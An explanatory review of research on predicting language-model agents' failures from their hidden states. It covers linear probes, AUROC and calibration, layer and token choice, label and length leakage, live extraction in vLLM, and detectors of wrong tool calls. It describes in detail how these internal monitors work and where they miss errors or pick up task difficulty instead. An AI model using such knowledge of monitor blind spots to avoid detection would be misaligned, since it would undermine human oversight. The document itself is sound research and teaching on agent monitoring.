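# Predicting a language-model agent's failure from its hidden states

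## Agents, hidden states and what counts as predicting a failure

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It writes text, calls a tool such as a search engine or a code interpreter, reads the result, and writes again until it finishes or runs out of turns. An agent can go wrong early and continue for a long time without any visible sign, so researchers have tried to predict failure from the numbers the model computes internally. They usually use a probe, a small classifier that estimates from some of these numbers how likely the agent is to fail.

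*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three small agents in WebShop, a simulated online shop. In an invented example based on that set-up, a user asks for waterproof hiking boots, women's size 8, for less than 90 dollars. The agent searches for "waterproof boots women 8" (step 1), leaving out the word "hiking", so the shop returns mostly rain boots. The agent opens a pair (step 2), goes back because it costs 110 dollars (step 3), opens a cheaper pair (step 4), picks the size (step 5) and the colour (step 6), checks that the description includes the word "waterproof" (step 7) and buys (step 8). The user gets rain boots instead of hiking boots, although the price and size are right and no step produces an error message.

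The whole attempt, from the request to the purchase, is one run, also commonly called a trajectory, rollout or episode. Each cycle of model output and shop response is one step, also called a turn or round. It is hard to say exactly when this run failed. The agent made the underlying mistake at step 1, but at step 7 it could still have noticed that the description never mentions hiking, and searched again. The outcome became final at step 8.

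The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector, or list of numbers, for that token, called a hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta often used in this research, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. Because the vector at any token depends on all the text before it, the hidden state at the end of step 1 could in principle reflect the mismatch between the search and the request. Whether it does has to be tested, because the numbers have no labels showing what they represent.

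This is where the probe comes in. In its most common form, logistic regression, it computes

failure score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each of its numbers, and b is a constant. The result lies between 0 and 1. Researchers fit w and b on runs whose outcome they already know and leave the language model itself unchanged. They need access to the model's internals for this, which companies that sell a proprietary model rarely give. An outsider has only surface features to go on: the length of the text, error messages, the probabilities of the output tokens. In the boots run, a monitor that counts error messages would have had nothing to count.

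### Three moments of prediction

Someone who wants to warn the shopper has three chances, and "before the error surfaces" means something different at each.

The earliest prediction comes before the agent has written anything. Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *Knowing Before Saying*, though on maths questions rather than agents. They used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model would solve the problem. At this point the agent has not yet left "hiking" out of its search, and another run from the same request might well include the word. The model computes the same hidden state each time it reads the same prompt, so the probe must give the same score to a run that will succeed and a run that will fail. Its prediction is therefore about all the runs that could follow from the prompt, not any particular one.

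A system can also intervene after the agent has written a tool call but before the call is executed. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) built a detector for this stage in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*. It scores the call using hidden states from the function name, the arguments and the closing bracket. If the score is too high, the system can block the call, ask the user to confirm it, or have the model rewrite it. Any error is already in the text by then, but the system can still prevent its effect. The paper also defines failure more narrowly, counting a call as wrong when its function name or arguments differ from those of a reference call, regardless of how the larger task would have turned out. The purchase at step 8 is hard to classify by that standard, because it is a well-formed instruction to buy the product on the page and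 is wrong only given a request made eight steps earlier.

A probe can also predict failure while the run is under way, several steps before it fails. Ruan and colleagues trained a separate probe at each of the first six steps to predict the final outcome. Here "before" means before the end of the run, so the decisive mistake may come before or after the step the probe reads. Their earliest probe reads the last token of the agent's first action, which in the boots run would be just after the faulty search. A high score there could reflect a mistake the agent has already made. In a run whose only mistake comes at step 6, the same score at step 1 would be a true forecast, made before any mistake. The probe is trained only on the final outcome, which does not distinguish these cases.

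### Ranking runs and giving probabilities

Most results in this field are reported as a single number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one. Suppose three runs failed, with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two succeeded, with scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The failed run has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie counts as half a correctly ranked pair. A probe that guesses gets an AUROC near 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

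In WebShop, with the small model Qwen3-1.7B as the agent, Ruan and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.591 after the first step and 0.896 after the third. This means a failed run received a higher failure score than a successful one in about 59% of pairs after the first step and about 90% after the third. Each AUROC covers only the runs still going at that step. Because there were 200 shopping tasks with four runs each, nearly all the pairs compare runs of different tasks, so differences in task difficulty could have raised the AUROC.

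AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all five scores in the small example by ten leaves it at 0.83, but if the new scores are read as probabilities, the average predicted risk of failure is about 5%, although three of the five runs failed. The new scores are poorly calibrated. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so of the runs to which a well-calibrated predictor gives a 70% chance of failure, about 70% should fail. A predictor can also be calibrated but unable to rank runs. If every run gets a failure score of 0.6, the prediction matches the observed frequency exactly, but every pair is tied and the AUROC drops to 0.5.

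Both defects appear in real data. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on trivia questions to predict whether it would answer correctly, then tested it on arithmetic. It ranked the questions very well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its probabilities were poor. Its Brier score, the mean squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.194, compared with 0.25 for answering "50%" every time. With arithmetic and other tasks added to the training data, the Brier score fell to 0.042, while the AUROC, which had little room to rise, reached 0.987.

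*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) reports the opposite case. One of its baselines predicts an agent's success from the average probability of the tokens the agent wrote. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on command-line tasks, this baseline had an AUROC of 0.482, slightly worse than guessing, but a nearly perfect calibration error of 0.006. (Calibration error is the average gap, across bins of predictions, between the predicted probability and the actual success rate.) The agent succeeded in 22.5% of these tasks, and the baseline very likely gave almost every run a probability near that figure. A probe on the same runs had a worse calibration error, 0.042, but was more useful because its AUROC was 0.650.

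Inaccurate probabilities are easier to fix than a bad ranking. Mammen and colleagues pass their probe's raw score through a rising curve fitted to known outcomes. This changes the probabilities but keeps the runs in the same order, so it cannot fix a bad ranking. A developer who wants to stop the 10% of runs that look most likely to fail needs only the order, but one who must decide whether a run's chance of success justifies continuing it needs probabilities that match actual success rates.

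### From trivia questions to agents

The idea predates language-model agents. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether language models can assess their own knowledge, and they measured this in two ways. For P(True), the model proposes an answer and then estimates the probability that it is correct. For P(IK), short for "I know", the model estimates before answering whether it will get the question right. To train P(IK), they sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share of correct ones as the target. This training adjusted the whole model, so P(IK) is not a probe in the sense used here. P(IK) responded to context as well as to the wording of the question. For an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when the relevant Wikipedia article preceded the question.

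Kadavath and colleagues also worried that P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is in general. They compared two models of equal size with different training data, on trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly. Each model's average P(IK) was higher on the questions it answered correctly than on those the other model did (0.463 against 0.408 for one model, 0.477 against 0.409 for the other). These differences are small, but they are in the direction expected if P(IK) partly reflects what the particular model knows.

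Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a separate classifier on a model's hidden states without changing the model. The dataset had 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not rely on facts about the test topic. Its average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the model. Prompting a model to judge the sentences, with a few solved examples, did little better than chance.

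They also explained how a model can produce a falsehood that a probe can then detect from the model's own hidden states. A model writes one token at a time and cannot take a token back. After "Pluto is the smallest", few true endings remain, and GPT-4 went on to call it the smallest dwarf planet, which it is not. A probe that reads the finished sentence may well flag the error, but too late to prevent it. An agent that has sent off its search is in a similar position, except that it may get further steps in which to recover.

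To find where in the text the signal is strongest, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes at every token from the end of the question to the end of the answer, in four models and on ten datasets. They found a strong signal right after the question, which they took to reflect the model's general ability to answer it. The signal faded as the model wrote, then peaked at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7b-instruct on maths problems, the AUROC was 0.72 at the end of the question and 0.92 at the answer.

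Orgad and colleagues also drew 30 answers to each question and used the probe to pick one. This raised accuracy on all three tasks, by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions. The difficulty of the question cannot explain the gain, because all 30 answers were to the same question. But they ran the probe on answers the model had already written, so it detected errors after the fact.

Afzal and colleagues tried to predict success before the model generated its first token. Their models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, solved maths problems by chain of thought, writing out intermediate steps before the answer. On test sets in which half of the solutions were correct, a small neural network predicted success from the prompt's hidden state with an accuracy of 60% to 76.4%. They also trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on the text of the prompt alone. Predictions from the hidden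 states were more accurate than BERT's on all six combinations of model and dataset, by 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points. This advantage is modest, and much of what was predictable could be predicted from the wording of the problem. Using hidden states from later in the solution did not always improve accuracy. On olympiad problems with Llama, accuracy was 76.4% before the solution began and 75.9% once it was complete, although on the algebra set AQuA it rose from 60% to 69.4%. Each model produced one solution per problem, without random sampling, so the data contain no problem that the same model both solved and failed.

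An agent takes a series of actions and receives responses from its environment between them, so predicting its failure involves more than judging a single answer. Mammen and colleagues describe earlier work on agents' internal states as mostly limited to single turns and decisions about tools, which is also true of the detector by Healy and colleagues. The 2026 papers cover whole runs, but not all of them predict failure early. Mammen and colleagues average the hidden states over every action except the final submission to measure confidence in completed work, while Ruan and colleagues score a run that is still in progress.

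A high failure score may mean that something is going wrong in this particular run, or only that the model usually fails this kind of task. In the second case, any other run of the same task would get a similar score.

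## How a failure probe is built

To build a failure probe, researchers collect finished runs, label them, recover the hidden states and fit a classifier. Fitting the classifier is quick. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained a related probe, which predicts whether a task needs a tool, on 900 examples in seconds on an ordinary processor. Collecting the runs takes far longer, and mistakes in labelling, splitting or timing can produce a misleadingly high AUROC.

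### Runs and labels

The agent first attempts many tasks whose outcome a program can check. Ruan and colleagues collected 800 runs for each pairing of a model with an environment and took each outcome from the environment. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) had two open models attempt 1,231 programming tasks up to ten times each, for a total of 22,714 runs, and tested the resulting code. The runs need to include enough successes and enough failures. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in only 106 of 477 runs, and with so few successes to calibrate on, the stopping rule of Ruan and colleagues saved no more than about 4% of the computation.

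The label determines what the probe learns to predict. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) labels each tool call 1 if it is incorrect and 0 if it is correct. In the boots run, the search that left out "hiking" would probably get a 1, and the correct choice of size would get a 0. Ruan and colleagues use the final outcome as the label, which would count all eight steps as failures, including the correct choice of size.

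Silva and colleagues run the tests after each edit and use the result to label every token up to the next edit. A run that eventually succeeds can therefore contain long stretches labeled "fails its tests". They also train probes to predict later test results, for example by pairing the hidden state at step 20 with the test result at step 30.

Some labels are very unbalanced. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) trains a probe to find the one step that made a run fail. In a run of 50 steps, a probe that never flagged a step would be right 98% of the time, so the training gives extra weight to the rare failing steps. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains some of its probes on a task's success rate rather than the outcome of a single attempt, so those probes estimate task difficulty.

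### Recovering the hidden states

Software that runs language models normally discards the hidden states, so researchers usually recover them by replay, feeding the recorded run back through the same model. A hidden state depends only on the text up to its token, so one pass over the finished text gives the same states the model computed while writing, and none of them contains information about what came later. Replay is also called teacher forcing, because the model receives the recorded token at every position, even where it would now choose a different one.

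The replay has to use exactly the same tokens as the original run, since a small difference in formatting would alter every vector after it. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, replayed coding runs that Silva and colleagues had published. They fed in the stored token IDs instead of rebuilding the text from the messages. They also checked that the model had loaded correctly by testing how well it predicted the recorded tokens.

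Two programs can compute slightly different hidden states from the same tokens. Schmitt-Ulms warns in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that such mismatches between vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, and transformers, a library common in research, can cause bugs. Anyone who fits a probe on states replayed in one program and plans to run it live in another should first test it on live states from the second program.

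Hidden states also take up a lot of storage space. Schmitt-Ulms calculates that those for 8,000 tokens at four layers of Qwen3-8B fill 268 megabytes. Silva and colleagues, whose coding runs had a median length of 36,000 tokens, saved space by keeping hidden states only for every fifth token.

### Which token and which layer

The choice of token depends on when the probe makes its prediction. Once the agent has written a tool call or a whole action, most researchers use the hidden state at the last token, because only that state can reflect the whole call or action. Logs do not always mark where a call begins and ends, so *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) pools hidden states over the step when these boundaries are missing.

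To choose a layer, researchers train a probe at several depths and compare the results. Silva and colleagues did this for two models with 40 layers each. The AUROCs below measure how well the probes predict whether the current code passes its tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 11 | Layer 21 | Layer 31 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
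| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.648 | 0.806 | 0.820 | 0.828 | 0.751 |
| Laguna-XS.2 | 0.591 | 0.705 | 0.727 | 0.705 | 0.649 |

The usual explanation for this pattern is that each layer adds to the vector what it has computed from the context. After one layer, the vector still mostly reflects the token itself. By the middle layers, it can combine information from many steps, such as a failed test and the edit that followed. The last layers prepare the choice of the next token, and Silva and colleagues suggest that features useful for that choice replace abstract information there. Their experiment shows the pattern but does not test this explanation.

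The best layer is not always in the middle of the model. Ruan and colleagues chose layer 14 for Llama-3.2-3B and layer 20 for Qwen-2.5-7B, but for Qwen3-1.7B the best layer was 28, the deepest they tried. If researchers pick the best of ten layers using the same runs on which they report the AUROC, part of the reported score is luck. Ruan and colleagues avoided this for Qwen-2.5-7B by choosing the layer on a separate pilot set. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* avoids choosing a layer by joining the vectors of all layers into one long input, which requires fitting many more weights.

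### One vector, an average or a sequence

A probe that reads a single vector takes little compute, and its score applies to a specific point in the text, but that score can depend heavily on which token the probe reads. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk et al., 2026) measured this in seven reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The models were not agents, and the main task was to predict whether the final answer would be harmful. The score of a single-token probe changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. Its mean AUROC was 0.720, compared with 0.913 for a probe on the average of the vectors and 0.925 for one that used max pooling, which takes the highest value in each vector dimension across tokens.

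Part of that gap came from the training data. Probes trained on the models' own reasoning and answers had single-token AUROCs from 0.712 to 0.934, while those trained on responses inserted into a fixed template had AUROCs from 0.353 to 0.713. Ruan and colleagues train and test on the same kind of token, the last token of an action, so single-vector probes for agents probably lose less performance than these averages suggest.

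Averaging makes the score steadier but slower to react. After 1,000 tokens, one more token accounts for only about a thousandth of the average, so a mistake late in a long run hardly changes it. Max pooling avoids this dilution, but a high value produced by an early mistake stays in the pooled vector even if the agent later corrects the mistake.

A trajectory-based probe also uses the order of the readings. Chrabąszcz and colleagues computed a score at every token and described the curve by its trend, volatility, peaks and final value. A second classifier predicted the outcome from these features. They tested the method on harmful answers, using 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. The curve features raised AUROC by an average of 0.217 in the 34 combinations where the ordinary probe scored below 0.70, but added little where that probe was already good.

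The curve features sometimes worked less well on new data. A classifier trained on the MATH problems lost 0.187 in AUROC on the simpler GSM8K math problems, while one trained on GSM8K lost only 0.033 on MATH. A recurrent network can also take the vectors themselves as input, in order, as *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) does for robots. It has many more parameters than a logistic regression and needs enough runs to fit them.

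### Fitting the probe

The numbers in a hidden state can differ greatly in scale, so researchers often standardise them first. From each number h they subtract its mean μ over the training runs and divide by its standard deviation s:

z = (h − μ) / s

The failure score, here called p, then comes from the same logistic formula as before, with z in place of h.

Fitting means finding the weights w and the constant b that minimise the loss

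L = −(1/N) Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

where N is the number of training examples and y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The first part of the loss is small when failures get scores near 1 and successes get scores near 0. The second part, called L2 regularisation, penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly.

The penalty matters because a hidden state has thousands of numbers and Ruan and colleagues had only 800 runs per pairing. With more weights than runs, a probe can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Ruan and colleagues fixed the strength of the penalty in advance, while Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues chose it by splitting the training data again, so the test runs had no influence on it.

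Suppose a model has hidden states of only two numbers, and at the end of step 1 in the boots run they are 1.8 and −1.0. Over the training runs, the first number has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the second a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The standardised values are

z = ((1.8 − 1.0)/0.5, (−1.0 − 0)/2) = (1.6, −0.5)

If the fitted weights are 1.2 and −0.8 and the constant is −0.3, then

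w·z + b = 1.2 × 1.6 + (−0.8) × (−0.5) − 0.3 = 2.02

and p = 1/(1 + exp(−2.02)) ≈ 0.88. The probe gives this run an 88% chance of failure. In another run of the same task the agent includes "hiking" in its search, and the hidden state is (0.9, 1.0). The same calculation gives z = (−0.2, 0.5) and a failure score of about 0.28.

The loss for the first run is −ln 0.88, or about 0.12, if it failed, and −ln 0.12, or about 2.1, if it succeeded, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. During training, a simple fitting method subtracts a small multiple of (p − y)z from w and the same multiple of p − y from b. If the run had succeeded and the multiple were 0.1, the weights would move from (1.2, −0.8) to about (1.06, −0.76) and the constant from −0.3 to −0.39, which would lower the run's score from 0.88 to 0.84. Many such corrections over all the training runs, together with the penalty, produce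 the final weights.

A more flexible classifier can fit patterns that a weighted sum misses, but a good score is harder to interpret, because the classifier may have computed the answer itself from simpler information in the hidden state. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used a linear probe to limit this risk. Ruan and colleagues also tried a small neural network with 256 hidden units in one setting, which saved about as much computation as the logistic regression.

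### Keeping the runs of a task together

WebShop has four runs per task. If three of them are in the training data and the fourth is in the test data, a probe can score well by identifying the task and predicting its usual outcome. Tasks are easy to identify from hidden states. In the coding data, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used hidden states to identify which software repository the agent was working on, with an AUROC of up to 1.00. All runs of a task therefore have to be on the same side of every split.

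Ruan and colleagues use cross-fitting, so that each run is scored by a probe that was not trained on its task. With five folds, for example, they would divide the 200 shopping tasks into five groups of 40, train a probe on the runs from four groups, score the runs from the fifth, and repeat until every group has been scored. The means and standard deviations used for standardising also have to come from the training runs alone. Cross-fitting prevents a probe from scoring a run based on earlier training on the same task, but the score may still depend on how closely the task resembles hard ones in the training set.

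### Checking the pipeline

A programming error can produce a good result without a real signal, or hide a real one. One check is to shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. Silva and colleagues got AUROCs between 0.500 and 0.507 this way. A value well above 0.5 would have pointed to a fault, such as test labels in the training data. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also replaced the hidden states with random noise and got results close to chance, as expected.

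A planted feature tests for the opposite error, missing a signal that is present. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues gave the probe an input that encodes the outcome, and the probe reached an AUROC of 1.000. This check matters because most of their results on hidden states are weak, and a broken pipeline would also give weak results. But a planted feature is the easiest signal to find, so the test does not prove that the same probe would detect a faint signal spread over 2,048 numbers.

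These checks cannot rule out that a probe detects only task difficulty. Shuffling labels across all runs also breaks the link between a task and its usual outcome, so the score of a probe that had learned only difficulty would drop to 0.5 as well. Run length poses a similar problem, because a linear fit to the hidden states explained up to 98% of its variation in the data of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues. They therefore compared their probes with a baseline that used only the position in the text, its logarithm and the number of turns so far.

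### Where along the run to test

Researchers sometimes compare runs at the same fraction of their length, such as 25%. This point comes after step 2 in an 8-step run and after step 10 in a 40-step run. A monitor that can tell how many steps have passed can therefore work out the final length, which nobody knows during a run. If failed runs tend to be longer, as they often are in coding, the final length helps predict the outcome.

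Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured this leak in Automata, a monitor that uses the record of the agent's actions instead of its hidden states. Its AUROC was 0.630 at the 25% mark but 0.566 at a fixed step by which it had read about as much of the run. The final length alone gave 0.614, so much of the apparent advantage came from information that a live monitor would not have. A probe is open to the same leak because hidden states encode position well. Cutting long runs to fit into memory can also cause the leak, because the amount of text left to read then depends on the final length. For this reason, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues excluded runs of more than 16,000 tokens instead of cutting them.

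Using fixed steps avoids the leak, but late steps include only the runs that are still going. This can raise the AUROC even if the probe gets no better. In the earlier example with five runs and an AUROC of 0.83, the only pair in the wrong order was a failed run with a score of 0.4 and a successful one with 0.5. If that failed run ends early, the four remaining pairs are all in the right order and the AUROC rises to 1, although no score has changed.

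Many runs can drop out. In the data of Ruan and colleagues, more than a third end within the first two steps. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied one large collection of coding runs in which 79,929 were available at turn 2 but only 35,554 at turn 20. To check whether prediction improved with time, they took the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns and scored those same runs at every earlier point. Prediction still improved, so the rise was not only an effect of runs dropping out.

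Silva and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested predictions up to 50 steps ahead. They removed the last 50 steps of every run so that they could test each prediction distance on the same tokens, but this excluded the shortest runs, nearly half of the total. They repeated the analysis with a limit of 15 steps, which kept at least 90% of the runs, and found the same pattern. Using the same long runs for every distance makes the comparison fair, but the result may not apply to short runs.

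### What live use requires

A live probe needs access to the model's weights and serving software that exposes hidden states. In *vLLM Hook v0* (March 2026), Ko and Chen still described vLLM's limited access to hidden states as an obstacle and offered a plug-in. vLLM has had its own extraction feature since version 0.18.0. Schmitt-Ulms explains that most users never need hidden states, and that storing them takes graphics memory the server also needs for other requests.

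The first version of vLLM's feature for extracting hidden states saved them only for the prompt. According to the current documentation, *Hidden State Extraction*, users can now save them for generated tokens too, which helps a probe that reads the end of each action. They still have to switch off chunked prefill, which processes long prompts in pieces.

Project DMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction* reports that vLLM's extraction feature slowed prompt processing by about 20% for single requests and 42% for batches of 32. Project DMX develops a competing tool, so its figures need independent confirmation. Its tests also saved far more data than a failure probe needs. One vector from Qwen3-8B takes up about 8 kilobytes, while the vectors for 8,000 tokens at four layers take up 268 megabytes. *vLLM Hook* reports that reading only the last token is much faster than vLLM's own method, and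 that the delay does not grow with prompt length.

Ruan and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs after which a probe that stops failing runs early has paid for itself:

N = C_data / (s·C − C_mon)

Here C_data is the one-off cost of collecting and replaying the training runs and fitting the probe, C is the average cost of a run, s is the share of that cost the probe saves, and C_mon is the cost of monitoring one run. If the preparation costs as much as 1,000 runs, the probe saves 20% and monitoring adds 5%, the probe breaks even after 1,000/(0.20 − 0.05), or about 6,700 runs. If monitoring adds 20% or more, the probe never breaks even. Ruan and colleagues counted only the tokens saved and did not measure the delay or the cost in money, so C_mon is unknown for their system.

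## Predicting a wrong tool call

An agent can call the wrong tool, give the right tool faulty arguments, or answer without the tool it needed. Suppose a user asks a finance agent, "I am borrowing 20,000 dollars at 6% interest over 5 years. What do I pay each month?" The agent has a tool called `loan_payment`, which takes the amount, the annual interest rate and the number of months, and another called `savings_growth`, which projects the value of a savings account. The correct call is

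`loan_payment(principal=20000, annual_rate=6, months=60)`

and the tool returns about 387 dollars. An agent that picks `savings_growth` has chosen the wrong tool. It could also pick the right tool but forget a bracket, leave out the interest rate, or invent a parameter such as `currency` that the tool does not have. If it writes `months=5`, the call has the right form but the wrong value, and the tool returns about 4,060 dollars. Finally, the agent might skip the tool and state a monthly payment of its own. Some studies also count the opposite error, calling a tool when none is suitable.

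Researchers usually decide whether a call is wrong by comparing it with a reference call. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025), the earliest of the five studies discussed below, requires an exact match, so a harmless difference in how an argument is written can count as an error. Healy and colleagues first convert the arguments to a standard form, but acknowledge that it is still hard to tell whether two different calls do the same thing.

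When an agent skips a tool call it should have made, a probe has no call to read. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* still labels such a step as an error. Healy and colleagues also count answering without the tool as an error, but their classifier takes its input from tokens inside the call, so it has no input when the agent skips the tool.

### One call, token by token

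Suppose the agent has read the question and the tool descriptions but has written nothing yet, and is about to write the faulty call with `months=5`. At this point, Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, use the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the agent will omit a necessary call or make an unnecessary one. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, average the hidden states of the last 32 tokens before the agent's output to predict whether the step requires a tool and how risky the next tool action is.

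Three methods use hidden states from the call itself. The classifier of Healy and colleagues joins vectors from the tool's name, the arguments and the closing bracket, so it cannot give a score until the agent has written the bracket. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* uses only the last token of the call. To detect wrong argument values, Ke and colleagues average over the whole call, including the tool's name and the punctuation.

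| Study | What it predicts | Tokens it uses | Is the call already written? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subramani and colleagues | Wrong call | All tokens of the call, decoded at every layer | Yes |
| Healy and colleagues | Wrong call | Start of the tool name, arguments, closing bracket | Yes |
| *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* | Wrong call | Last token of the call | Yes |
| Ke and colleagues | Wrong argument values | Whole call | Yes |
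| Ke and colleagues | Unnecessary or missing call | Last token of the prompt | No |
| Tatsat and Shater | Need for a tool, risk of the action | Last 32 tokens before the output | No |

A classifier that needs the closing bracket can detect an error only after the model has written the call, though still before the system executes it. The text it reads already contains `months=5`, and a second language model could check that text against the question. To predict the error, a probe would have to read the hidden state just after `months=`, before the model has chosen the number. None of the five studies reports a result for a probe placed there. Before the call exists, they predict only whether the agent will or should use a tool, or how risky the action will be.

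### Detecting errors in a finished call

Subramani and colleagues use the hidden states less directly than an ordinary probe does. A model normally converts only the last layer's hidden state into a token. They apply the same conversion to every earlier layer, which produces a draft of the call at each one. For a question about rain in Sydney, layer 5 of Llama3-8B-Instruct produced random fragments, layer 25 produced scattered words such as "weather" and "Sydney", and layer 32, the last, produced the final call. A small classifier uses each draft's similarity to the final call, along with the probability the model assigned to that call, to predict whether the call is wrong. The idea is that a call is more likely to be right if it takes shape gradually than if it changes abruptly in the last few layers.

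The classifier was trained on 1,500 synthetic queries covering 50 tools and tested on 750 more. The main measure gives one point for executing a correct call, zero for holding a call back, and a penalty for executing a wrong one. With a one-point penalty, the best classifier earned 0.100 points per query for Llama3-8B-Instruct, against 0.033 for the stronger of two baselines. With a nine-point penalty, it earned 0.024, while the baselines earned zero, the same as an agent that never calls a tool. Relying directly on the model's own probability lost 0.323 points per query. The classifier was no better calibrated than the baselines, so its advantage came from separating correct calls from wrong ones.

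Healy and colleagues report accuracies of up to 86.4% for a small neural network that predicts wrong tool calls from the hidden states of the last layer. Their questions come from Glaive, a public collection of conversations that involve tools, and cover areas such as personal finance, health and shopping. A comparison with a classifier that approves every call shows that accuracy depends heavily on the proportion of calls that are wrong.

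| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy if every call is approved | Wrong calls flagged | Flagged calls that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86% | 76% | 53% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 57% | 61% | 71% |
| Qwen-7B | 74% | 83% | 62% | 34% |

For Qwen-7B, two out of three flags were false alarms, and approving every call would have been more accurate than using the classifier. The flags were usually right for GPT-OSS-20B, but the classifier missed almost half of the wrong calls. For two of the models, the calls counted in the results add up to 2,411, the size of the whole dataset, although the paper describes setting aside only 20% for testing. It is unclear whether the results come only from calls that the classifier had not seen in training.

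The paper compares the classifier with two baselines that run the agent three times on the same question and check whether its calls agree. These baselines had accuracies of about 94% to 95%. For GPT-OSS-20B, the classifier found 53% of the wrong calls, while the baselines found 79%. The paper attributes higher recall to the classifier, meaning that it finds a larger share of the wrong calls, but the figure it uses for this model, 0.86, is an average over correct and wrong calls. The classifier found more wrong calls than the baselines only for Qwen-7B. Its main advantage is that it needs no extra generations.

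*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* tested a wider range of models, 18 in all, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It used 750 questions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public test of tool use, and its main analysis excluded models that got 20% or more of them wrong. For most of the remaining models, the probe's AUROC was above 0.80 at most layers and peaked in the middle to late layers. The last layer, which Healy and colleagues used, may therefore not be the best choice. AUROCs were about 0.06 higher on average for the 70-billion-parameter models than for those with about 8 billion. Better tool use does not seem to explain this difference, since accuracy on the questions had almost no relation to the probe's AUROC among the nine smaller models.

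The programming language could explain part of the probes' scores. Llama-3.3-70B got about 96% of the Python questions right, but only 58% of the Java questions and 76% of the JavaScript ones, and a hidden state at the end of a call very likely reflects the call's language. Based on the paper's accuracy figures, a run-blind predictor, which never sees the call and here knows only the question's language, would have an average AUROC of about 0.72 for the nine smaller models and 0.74 for the four largest. This is a large part of what the probes achieved, though the small difference between the two groups suggests that language does not explain all of the larger models' advantage. The test sets were also small. Llama-3.3-70B's had about 225 calls, of which only about 24 were wrong.

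Training after the initial language modelling also seemed to matter. Among the smaller models, the probes' AUROC was about 0.05 higher on those with general instruction training than on those trained specifically for tool use. Of two models built on Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's general-purpose version had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.95, while Hermes-3, which its developers trained for tool use, had one between 0.72 and 0.83. However, Meta's version got only 53% of the calls right, and nearly four-fifths of its errors were arguments of the wrong data type, such as text in place of a number, compared with about a third of Hermes-3's errors. A wrong data type may be easier to detect than a wrong value, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

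Ke and colleagues come closest to testing errors like `months=5`. They kept only parseable calls that used a suitable tool, and labelled a call invalid if its argument values differed from the reference. The models made the errors themselves, in 16 attempts per question. The detector's AUROC ranged from 0.856 to 0.895 across six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. On the same Qwen3-4B data, it reached 0.886, while their reproduction of the classifier by Healy and colleagues reached 0.856.

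Here, too, the source of a question partly predicts whether the call will be invalid. For Qwen3-4B, about 10% of calls were invalid in Glaive, 37% in xLAM and 49% in ToolACE. Based on the published counts, a predictor that knows only which of these three collections a question came from would have an AUROC of about 0.71. Ke and colleagues left out BFCL because its error rate was 3.5%, which would have let a probe score well by recognising the source. Their detector's AUROC of 0.886 shows that it picks up more than the collection, but that could still include how hard each question is. With 16 attempts per question, they could have compared valid and invalid calls for the same question, but the AUROC they report pools all the questions.

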